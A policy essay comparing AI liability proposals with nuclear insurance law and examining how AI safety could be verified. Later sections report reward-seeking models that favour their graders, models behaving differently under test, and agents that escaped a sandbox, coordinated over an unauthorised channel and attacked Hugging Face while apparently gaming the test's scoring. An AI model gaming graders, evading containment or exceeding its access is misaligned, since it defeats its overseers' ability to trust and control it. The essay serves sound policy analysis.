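Friedman's rule discourages carelessness better than equal shares, because the responsible company loses everything before its competitors pay. It also gives those competitors a reason to monitor each other, and perhaps to form a mutual insurer, as many large US law firms have done. But AI companies guard their secrets, so they may find it hard to inspect a rival whose damages they would have to help pay. After a $500 billion disaster, the rule could bankrupt careful companies along with the careless one.

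### What cyber insurance suggests

Daniel Schwarcz is one of the insurance scholars who doubted that insurers make good regulators. He and Josephine Wolff have applied that argument to AI, drawing on cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. According to Trout, they think insurers would struggle to judge how risky a particular AI company's technology was, so premiums would depend mainly on facts that are easy to check, such as the company's size and the industries it served.

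In the care model, such premiums give a developer no reason to take extra care over the insured part of the loss. Insurance can also make it harder to learn from accidents. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that companies and cyber insurers sometimes suppress investigation findings to keep them out of court.

Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks basic safeguards, even if they cannot calculate an exact price. Cyber insurers, for example, have required customers to use more than a password to log in. He adds that even a crude premium based on size would discourage developers from expanding too fast. Government agencies would also struggle to measure the risk, because most of the experts work for the developers.

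*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, credits cyber insurers' requirements with improving security across many businesses. CSIS, a Washington research institute, says, however, that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

Trout also points out that cyber insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. In 2017 they paid out only 32.4% of their premium income in claims, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. This shows that they charged enough to stay profitable, but not that they prevented attacks, which is the point in dispute.

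The reply about minimum safeguards is the strongest, because insurers can require safeguards as a condition of cover without pricing the risk precisely. But someone has to know which safeguards prevent catastrophes, and there is much less experience of this in AI than in computer security. Insurers could at least begin to estimate the costs. The US government has made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

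### Insurers are leaving

Many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks altogether, a trend Gregory Allen discusses in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In April 2026, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers applied for such exclusions in 2026, though they may not all use them immediately. AIG told a state regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.

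Some specialist insurers offer AI cover, but Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance in total. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds.

Allen is mainly worried about the businesses that use AI, since many will avoid any activity they cannot insure. He proposes four remedies:

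- a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential reporting system for aviation
- a working group of federal and state officials to deal with the exclusions before they become standard
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, in layers like those of the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress would prepare now but introduce in stages
- government licences for independent organisations that check AI companies against agreed standards

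The database is the cheapest of these and would help with the others, because insurers lack basic figures on how often AI causes harm and how much that harm costs. The backstop needs more justification. Insurers are reluctant now, much as they were in 1957, but reactor suppliers were then threatening to stay out of the industry unless they were protected. AI developers have gone ahead without protection, and Trout and colleagues put technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year.

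This weakens the case for a cap to get the industry started. It also gives the government less to bargain with, because developers may not accept strict conditions for protection they can do without. A large court award could change that. Allen's idea of preparing a backstop in advance makes sense because Congress could settle the conditions before companies were asking for an urgent rescue.

### Harms that no fund could repay

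Some AI disasters could be too large for any of these schemes. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. If AI helped someone cause a similar pandemic, a $15 billion fund would cover 0.15% of that amount, and a $200 billion fund would cover 2%.

A cap would hardly matter to the victims of such a disaster, because the developer and its insurers would run out of money with or without one. For the same reason, removing the cap would not make the developer more careful. No insurance can compensate anyone for human extinction, which some experts consider possible, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for it either. Since no one could pay the indemnity, his fee would in effect be a tax on dangerous training runs.

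The tax could still be useful because developers would pay it in advance, and Weil's damages for near-misses could be useful too. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insuring smaller disasters may help prevent larger ones with similar causes. This is plausible for a security flaw that first causes a minor incident, but less plausible for a failure that gives no warning.

A national fund would also not settle who pays victims in other countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the worst AI harms would exceed any single state's ability to respond, and that rivalry between countries makes it hard to agree on an international fund. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology when the public benefit is unclear. If taxpayers do underwrite it, a low cap could be harmful even though it would make no difference in the worst cases. A $15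 billion cap would spare a trillion-dollar company most of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, even though the company could have paid all of it.

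## Bills that trade legal protection for safety practices

Some lawmakers have proposed a simpler arrangement than compulsory insurance or a state backstop. If a developer follows approved safety practices, the people it harms lose some or all of their right to sue. A 2002 US law already offers similar protection to companies that sell anti-terrorism products, but unlike the AI bills, it requires them to buy insurance.

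### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that fear of lawsuits would not keep useful security products off the market. The Department of Homeland Security's *What is the SAFETY Act?* still states this aim. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), covers both products and services, such as baggage scanners and teams of guards.

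A company can apply to the Secretary of Homeland Security for two levels of protection. For the basic level, the Secretary considers whether the product works, how large the claims against its seller might be, and whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without protection. An approved seller must buy liability insurance in an amount the Secretary certifies, and its liability is capped at that amount.

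Suppose a scanner company must carry $50 million of insurance, and its faulty scanner misses a bomb that does $400 million of damage. Victims can recover at most $50 million from the company, all of it paid by the insurer. They cannot win punitive damages, and any compensation they have received from other sources reduces what they can recover.

The nuclear law of 1957 offered victims more, because the government added $500 million to the owner's $60 million of insurance. On the SAFETY Act's terms, victims of a reactor accident could have claimed only the $60 million. The SAFETY Act promises no federal money, and the Secretary cannot demand a policy so expensive that it unreasonably distorts the product's price. (Congress supports terrorism insurers through a separate law, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which the federal procurement rule *50.203 General* calls complementary.)

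For the higher level, the Secretary also reviews the product's design, using safety and hazard analyses from the seller. If the product passes, courts presume that the seller has the "government contractor defence", which normally protects companies that build equipment to government specifications. The seller may then owe victims nothing. Victims can defeat the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in what it told the Secretary during the review.

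A company that lies to get this protection can therefore lose it, but later misconduct matters much less. Under the statute's wording, a seller keeps the presumption even if it discovers a dangerous fault a year after approval and hides it. The cap also has no exception for carelessness, though the Act does not protect anyone who takes part in terrorism or a related crime.

An AI system designed to detect terrorist attacks could already qualify for protection under the SAFETY Act. A general-purpose chatbot probably could not, because the Act covers only technology designed, modified or bought specifically to fight terrorism. The chatbot's developer would also struggle to show that it would not release the product without legal protection, since AI companies have already released such products without it.

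### The Las Vegas shooting

On 1 October 2017 a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a concert crowd, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert venue. Fortune (2018) reported that in July 2018 MGM filed federal complaints against more than 1,000 people who had been at the concert, arguing that the SAFETY Act protected it from their claims. MGM based this argument on the government's approval of its security contractor, Contemporary Services, according to Courthouse News.

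Eglet, a lawyer whose firm represented hundreds of victims, replied that the Act covered the contractor but not MGM, according to Buildings' *MGM and Mandalay Bay Shooting Victims Reach Settlement*. The Act's wording partly supports each side. A seller's insurance must also protect its customers, and MGM was a customer. But the cap applies to claims against "a Seller", and the insurance has to cover customers only for their part in using the approved product. The victims also complained about what happened in the hotel, where the gunman had spent several days collecting rifles, and the contractor's work at the concert had little to do with that.

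MGM used the Act to move victims' lawsuits from state courts to federal court, but then settled. More than 4,400 people had made claims, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reports that a judge approved an $800 million settlement in 2020, of which insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million. MGM did not admit liability.

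The settlement did not resolve whether a customer can use its supplier's approval as a defence, and nobody can tell how much the threat of that defence reduced the amount paid. The same question arises with AI, because thousands of businesses build products on a few developers' models.

### California's SB 813

The policy analyst Dean Ball developed the idea behind California's bill in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to let private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, check that they met a "heightened standard of care". In return, nobody could bring a tort claim (an ordinary civil suit for harm) against a developer over a user's misuse of its system. Developers would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection laws.

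The March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered much broader protection. The state's attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a company could defend itself against any claim for injury or property damage by showing that the AI product was certified when the harm occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer of the certified AI.

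A certifier could withdraw a certificate, so a developer could lose its legal protection even after passing review. But withdrawal after an accident would not have helped people already hurt. The attorney general could also remove a certifier's status if a product it had approved caused significant harm. That would have punished the certifier but left the developer's defence intact.

In April 2025, after the committee criticised the defence, McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The presumption would apply only to developers, and a victim could overcome it with admissible evidence that the developer had not taken due care. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to produce such evidence, so the amendment removed most of the protection. The committee then passed the bill by 10 votes to 0.

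Later versions dropped even the presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system by January 2028 for designating expert AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for much the same result in 2025, saying that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards.

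A companion law creates a public register of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that, from January 2029, the law will bar unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones.

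No version of SB 813 described in these records required a developer to carry insurance or set up a fund for victims. Under the 2025 shield, victims could have recovered nothing from a certified developer that was merely careless, whereas Price-Anderson lets victims of a careless reactor owner claim up to the cap.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a narrower federal bill in June 2025, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use it for clients.

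The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the AI, and keep both up to date. The card describes the model's uses, test results and known limits, and the specification describes how the developer intends it to behave. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* explains that the developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each removal in writing. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* adds that the developer would have to tell professionals how the system can fail.

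A developer must keep meeting these conditions, so one that let its documents go out of date would no longer qualify. But the conditions concern disclosure, so a developer could meet them by honestly describing a dangerous product. Neither summary mentions an outside body that would check the documents before the protection took effect.

Senator Cynthia Lummis said the RISE Act would not create "blanket immunity" and that professionals would remain responsible for the advice they gave (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). Like nuclear law, the bill would protect the supplier, here the AI developer, and leave the cost with the user, here the professional.

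This works fairly well when the professional could have caught the mistake. If an AI system recommends ten times the normal dose of a drug and the doctor doesn't check it, the patient can still sue the doctor. But if the system misses a tumour that no careful doctor would have seen on the scan, the doctor was not negligent and the developer would be immune, so the patient might get nothing. The bill's summaries describe no insurance or compensation fund for such patients.

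The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action on it since its introduction.

### Illinois and the billion-dollar threshold

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026, would have protected AI developers from liability for the worst accidents. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing.

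The shield would apply to "critical harms", which kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would also have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system doing something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would owe nothing for these harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

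Suppose an AI agent damages computer systems without human direction, in a way that meets the bill's definition. It injures nobody, and its developer was careless but not reckless. If the developer has enough money to pay, the threshold produces this result:

| Property damage | Developer pays under ordinary negligence law | Developer pays under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
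| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |

Under a liability cap, a company whose accident causes damage above the cap still owes the full capped amount. Under SB 3444, a developer that would owe $900 million for an accident could owe nothing if the accident caused another $200 million of damage. A developer would have a financial reason to prevent moderate accidents but very little to prevent the largest ones, apart from the risk that a court would find it reckless.

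To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests at release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model it deployed itself, but if it ignored that part after release, it would keep its legal protection unless its conduct was reckless. The developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

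No outside body had to confirm any of this. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. That evaluation would have been a real outside check, but the developer could have kept its legal protection even with a poor result. The bill required no insurance and provided no money for victims.

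Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI said it supported "approaches like" SB 3444 because they focused on reducing serious harm. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass in a state that had been a leader in regulating AI. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 into May but never voted on the bill. On 22 May, the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

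That month the legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Governor Pritzker indicated that he would sign it. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that only state agencies could enforce the bill's rules, since it gives private citizens no new right to sue.

### How the bills compare with the nuclear bargain

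The SAFETY Act is the closest of these laws to the Price-Anderson Act because it requires insurance that pays victims. The AI bills would have limited lawsuits without requiring such insurance.

| Law or bill | Protection | Outside check on safety | What removes the protection | Money set aside for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | Liability cap of about $16 billion | NRC review, then inspections | Nothing, once an accident has happened | Insurance and payments by all owners, up to the cap |
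| SAFETY Act | Cap equal to the required insurance, or possibly no liability | Government review before approval | Lying in the application removes the presumption of no liability | Insurance, up to the cap |
| SB 813, March 2025 | No liability | Private certifier | Losing the certificate before the harm, or intentional misconduct | None |
| RISE Act | No liability for errors in professional use | None before the protection applies | Missing or outdated disclosures | None |
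| SB 3444 | No liability for critical harms | None required | Intentional or reckless conduct, or breaking the safety protocol before release | None |

Under SB 3444, a reckless AI developer would have faced unlimited liability, whereas the Price-Anderson Act caps a reactor owner's liability however badly it behaves. But victims of a reckless reactor owner have money to claim, while a reckless developer's victims would have to prove what went on inside the company, which might then be unable to pay.

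### The federal position in late 2026

On 20 March 2026, the Trump administration published a framework for AI legislation recommending that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, 2026). The recommendation resembles Ball's shield against liability for user misuse, but Ball would have required developers to submit to outside checks in return.

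By October, officials were relying on lawsuits to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of control. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a security breach, the administration's new AI task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, but it did not specify the consequences for companies that failed to do so.

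Most accident law is state law, so the March recommendation would remove some of the liability that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on. For example, if a hacker used a chatbot to attack a hospital, the hospital might have no claim against the developer under the framework, because the hacker is a third party acting unlawfully.

Existing law is also unclear about what it requires of developers. Eastland reports that few precedents show who must pay when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. The user's instructions may also have contributed to the harm. Anat Lior, a law professor, is more optimistic. She told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining a system's inner workings, as they can when a self-driving car runs a red light. This should help in simple cases, but no similarly clear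 rule establishes how many tests a developer should have run before releasing a model. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California has since sued the company.

Some members of Congress want to widen liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties to make both developers and users civilly and criminally liable when people misuse advanced AI. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

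In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a more detailed proposal, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for accidents that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. In Illinois, SB 3444 used almost the same thresholds for deaths and property damage to end a careless developer's liability.

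The Institute's bill would exempt businesses that only use or distribute a model, and cancel contracts that make them pay the developer's share. This resembles nuclear channelling, but the Institute's summary does not mention compulsory insurance, so victims could easily win their cases against a developer that could not pay. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. That could discourage free releases, since the developer would have no control over what people did with the model.

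Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs sponsored the ATOMIC Act, which would have Department of Energy laboratories test advanced AI for nuclear risks, such as helping someone build a weapon. It also covers AI that produces "restricted data", atomic energy law's term for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) describes no liability cap, insurance or indemnity in the bill. Maloy's legislative assistant presented the bill as research that might inform later rules.

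### Would developers adopt standards without a shield?

Supporters of a shield want companies to know in advance what the law requires of them. Lummis promised "predictable standards", and McNerney's office originally presented SB 813 as a system of voluntary standards that would give legal protection to developers who met them (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). A group of academics and other experts argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, said such a system would turn flexible safety practices into enforceable standards.

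Others worry more about losing useful products. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that founders will build fewer general-purpose tools if they face crippling penalties for how other people use them. It would rather regulate harmful uses than the development of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) cites Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media as innovations that benefited from limited liability.

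That list includes only successes. US nuclear power has had a liability cap since 1957, yet utilities almost stopped ordering new reactors after the late 1970s. Protection from lawsuits may help a new industry, but it does not guarantee growth.

The need for predictability is a better argument for immunity, but it supports clear standards more strongly. SB 813 as enacted lets a developer show a court that it passed a recognised audit. This gives the developer some assurance, and victims can still argue that the audit missed something important.

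Recent events also weaken the claim that developers will accept outside checks only in return for legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the compulsory audits in Illinois's SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). A bipartisan discussion draft from two U.S. House members would similarly require large developers to hire licensed verifiers twice a year. TechNet's complaint about incentives is still fair for California's law, because hiring an auditor costs money and the law doesn't require it. Nobody will know how many developers volunteer until the system is running.

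### What a certificate costs the public

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis makes the fullest case against immunity. It argues that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks or do more than the certifier asked. A business using the product might even avoid investigating its dangers to avoid being accused of causing harm intentionally. The analysis also predicts that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

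Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage, and a $5 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would reduce expected damage by $10 million a year, so courts applying the negligence rule should expect the developer to take it. A developer that skips it can expect to pay $20 million a year in damages, so the $5 million is worth spending. Under the original SB 813 shield, the same developer would save nothing by taking the measure unless its certifier required it. The public's safety would then depend on whether the certifier knew about the measure and would insist on it.

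Critics doubted that the certifiers would be independent enough. Fathom told the committee that perhaps only a handful of organisations were qualified to do the work, and that it was one of them. Under the original bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence. The final law is stricter. It lets developers pay auditors market rates but bars them from making the payment depend on the result. That removes the most direct pressure on auditors, but an unhappy client may still hire someone else the next year.

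The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the original bill even though it offered companies near-total immunity. The chamber said that terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care" were too vague, and that the attorney general lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. If companies could not tell what would qualify them for a certificate or make them lose it, the bill would not have given them the predictability its supporters promised.

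A coalition of California advocacy groups objected most strongly to leaving victims without compensation. In its example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane, and the certified developer owes the families nothing because it didn't intend the crash. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argue more generally that insurance should complement clear tort liability rather than replace it.

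Nuclear insurers have a much stronger reason to get their inspections right than SB 813's certifiers would have had. If the reactor insurers' pool misjudges a plant, it may have to pay $500 million, whereas a certifier that approved a dangerous AI product would have risked only its official status. Lawmakers could have required certifiers to insure the products they approved, which would have given victims some compensation and made lax certification expensive. The Californian coalition preferred the simpler remedy of requiring developers to meet safety standards without changing their liability.

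## Can an AI developer's safety be verified as a reactor's is?

A certifier or insurer that stands to lose money has good reason to inspect carefully, but it also has to know what to look for. Reactor inspectors have a fixed design, well-understood physics and a numerical risk goal, while AI evaluators work on models that change every few months and may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

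### What inspectors can measure

A reactor's basic design stays the same for decades, and engineers know how it can fail. If cooling stops, the fuel keeps producing heat and eventually melts. Engineers trace the sequences of faults that could lead to a meltdown and multiply the probabilities along each one. Suppose a reactor loses its main water supply once every ten years, a relief valve then sticks open one time in 50, and the operators respond wrongly one time in 100. The chance of all three in a year is

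1/10 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1 in 50,000

Adding up all such sequences gives the plant's yearly chance of core damage. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 as a benchmark. If all 94 operating US reactors were at that level, core damage would occur at one of them about every 106 years on average. The benchmark supports the NRC's broader 1986 goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident. Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident of any kind, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year.

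These estimates can be badly wrong. Insurers' prices in 1973 implied far more accidents than the government's engineers expected, and no calculation predicted the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom. But inspectors can use the method to identify which pumps and valves matter most, and owners and regulators can debate a specific number.

The same arithmetic is much less reliable for AI. A stuck valve can confuse a reactor's operators, but it cannot look for a way around them, as a capable AI system can. Suppose a developer tests a model behind three barriers, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a million. But a model that can get past one barrier is probably good at getting past others. If each remaining barrier then stops it only half the time, the chance is

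1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1 in 400

which is 2,500 times higher. Nobody has a good way to estimate that "half" for a model more capable than the last one.

AI is easier to check than a reactor in one respect, because a developer can easily run a model 30,000 times, while nobody can test even a thousand reactors to destruction. If the model never fails and the runs are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 1 in 10,000. The result applies only to situations like the ones in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

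There is evidence that training can undermine the second condition. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which rewarded the model for good results but included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The experiment does not show that released models, which do get safety training, behave well only for graders. But it suggests that a model can learn to favor its grader, which steel cannot do, so a good test score is weaker evidence of safety than a pressure test on a steel vessel.

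### How quickly a test goes out of date

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can do. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

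President Trump's 2025 order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. If the trend continued, the length of the tasks AI models can do would double five times in that period. By the end of an AI review that took 18 months, the newest models could do tasks 32 times as long as those the model under review could do.

Longer tasks also make the tests more expensive. An evaluator who wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two skilled people to time each one, would need

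50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert work

or about $1 million at $300 an hour, before testing a single model. At the current pace, the newest models could outgrow the tasks within months.

Computers can check the answers to many coding and mathematics problems, but work that depends on judgement is harder to score. METR added some of this work to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said that much more work was needed. A safety inspector has the same difficulty, because predicting whether a model would misuse an opportunity is closer to a judgement than to a coding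 problem with one right answer.

Trout and colleagues conclude that insurance premiums based on past claims will always be out of date. They would use performance tests instead, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks on a customer's network. They also warn that models' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so the worst incidents may be getting worse.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, would rely more on documents. Developers would record the safety trade-offs they made and why, and a federal body would certify their practices, as part of a bargain like the Price-Anderson Act. These records would help an investigator after an accident. But Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan before Fukushima, where officials followed formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. They also read the US law too favourably,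 crediting the liability cap with encouraging companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily, when reactor owners had to meet the NRC's standards to get a licence.

### The federal arrangement of 2026

The US government has begun to check some models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the leading models up to 30 days in advance. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

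In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, argued that this amounts to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive as a description of the pressure on developers, since a company that has seen the government pull a rival's products off the market will probably ask before releasing its own.

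The arrangement lacks several parts of a nuclear-style bargain. The NRC publishes its standards, inspects plants after approving them and gives owners a liability cap. AI developers get no cap, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. An insurer could not offer a discount for passing the government's tests without knowing what the tests covered.

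Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model gives dangerous help with a known type of weapon or cyberattack, but it is a short time to investigate the developer itself. METR needed 11 weeks to study a single question at Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models improve much faster than expected may have too little time to build safeguards. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free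 for the work.

The data included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A public test could not have produced this information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index combining scores from many tests, gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

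That range is acceptable for a warning but too wide to set a price. If a state backstop charged a developer $100 million a year multiplied by its speed-up, the developer would owe between $110 million and $290 million a year, depending on the analyst's choices. Each side would hire analysts to argue for the figure that favored it.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions, describe the important ones and state its main conclusions about risk.

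The access was useful even so, because METR could compare the company's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that the company considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

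METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

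METR (2026) had also found that the company's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. A certifier that accepted the developer's own paperwork would have missed these problems.

However, the arrangement depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic was not required to invite METR in, whereas an NRC inspector has a legal right to enter a plant, and the agency can shut the plant down. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. A developer with billions of dollars of liability at stake would have a much stronger reason to do so.

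Secrecy may be a smaller problem than it appears. INPO, the reactor industry's inspection body, keeps its ratings private, but insurers see them and can charge a badly run plant more. An AI insurer could likewise set premiums, or a regulator could stop a test, based on unpublished evidence. The public would have to trust the insurer or regulator, and a legislature could help by reviewing its work confidentially. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena METR's full report from Anthropic.

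### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from OpenAI and a small outside team to which it gave access.

Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was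 scored.

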